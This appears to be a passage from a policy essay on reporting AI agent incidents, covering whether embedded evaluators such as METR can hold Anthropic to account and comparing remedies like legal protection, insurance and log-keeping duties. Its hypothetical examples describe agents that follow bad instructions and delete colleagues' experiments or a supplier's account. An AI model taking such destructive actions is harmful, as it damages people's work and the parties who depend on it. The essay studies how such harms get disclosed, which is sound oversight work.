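Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on an AI company for access can hold it to account. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw its access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but finding an unreported incident mainly requires access, and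 withdrawing that access after an embarrassing report would itself attract attention.

Embedded assessors could find cases where an agent followed instructions and caused harm among the laboratory's own staff, who use agents constantly. If an engineer's agent followed a bad instruction and deleted a colleague's experiments, METR might see the log and question the engineer. Customers' cases are much harder to find because most of the evidence stays with the customer, and whatever the laboratory holds may be customer data, which it can remove from a report.

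### Which remedies reach harmful successes?

| Remedy | How it could lead to disclosure | Can it reach an agent that did what it was told? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for reports | Lowers the risk of reporting | Yes, unless it covers only flaws or accidents |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Lets outsiders look without fear of a lawsuit | Only if the harm is visible from outside |
| FLARE-AI | Reduces the work of reporting | Yes, though its wording favours flaws |
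| EU product liability | Gives victims a reason to claim and courts a way to get evidence | Sometimes, if people could expect a safer product |
| Insurance | Pays the deployer for describing a loss | Yes, if the policy doesn't require a malfunction |
| Duties to keep logs | Preserve the instruction and permissions | Yes, but somebody has to look |
| Embedded assessors | Let outsiders find and publish incidents | Mainly in the laboratory's own use |

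Insurance looks like the most promising remedy for the company with the 212 accounts because it is the only one here that rewards the deployer directly, though it is largely untested for this purpose. A workable policy might cover harm from correct actions, on condition that the client keeps its logs and lets the insurer share an anonymous report with an incident database.

### Would protection excuse the harm?

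Many companies will want legal protection before they share such an account, but that protection could shield them from accountability. A company could report an incident quickly, declare the evidence confidential and leave victims unable to use it in court. Allmendinger and colleagues found that when companies in their study made their systems safer after an incident, they were responding to regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, for example, recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars. If legal protection weakened that pressure, companies might report more incidents but do less to make their systems safer.

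Lawmakers can avoid most of this by protecting the report and the person who filed it, while keeping liability for the harm. If the administrator reported the deletions under such a law, the employer couldn't discipline the administrator for reporting, and a supplier couldn't use the report in court. The supplier could still sue over the late payment and demand the invoices, the agent's log and the written rule. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a similar distinction in healthcare. Courts generally can't use a report that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, but they can still use the patient's medical record as evidence.

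This works only if the victims know they have something to ask for. A patient usually knows which hospital provided the treatment, but a supplier may not suspect that an agent deleted an account. The protection could therefore depend on telling the people harmed what happened and that an agent was involved. Some companies would then decide not to report, because the notice might provoke the claim they feared. Without this condition, however, a company could receive legal protection for reporting an incident to a database without ever telling the suppliers it had harmed.
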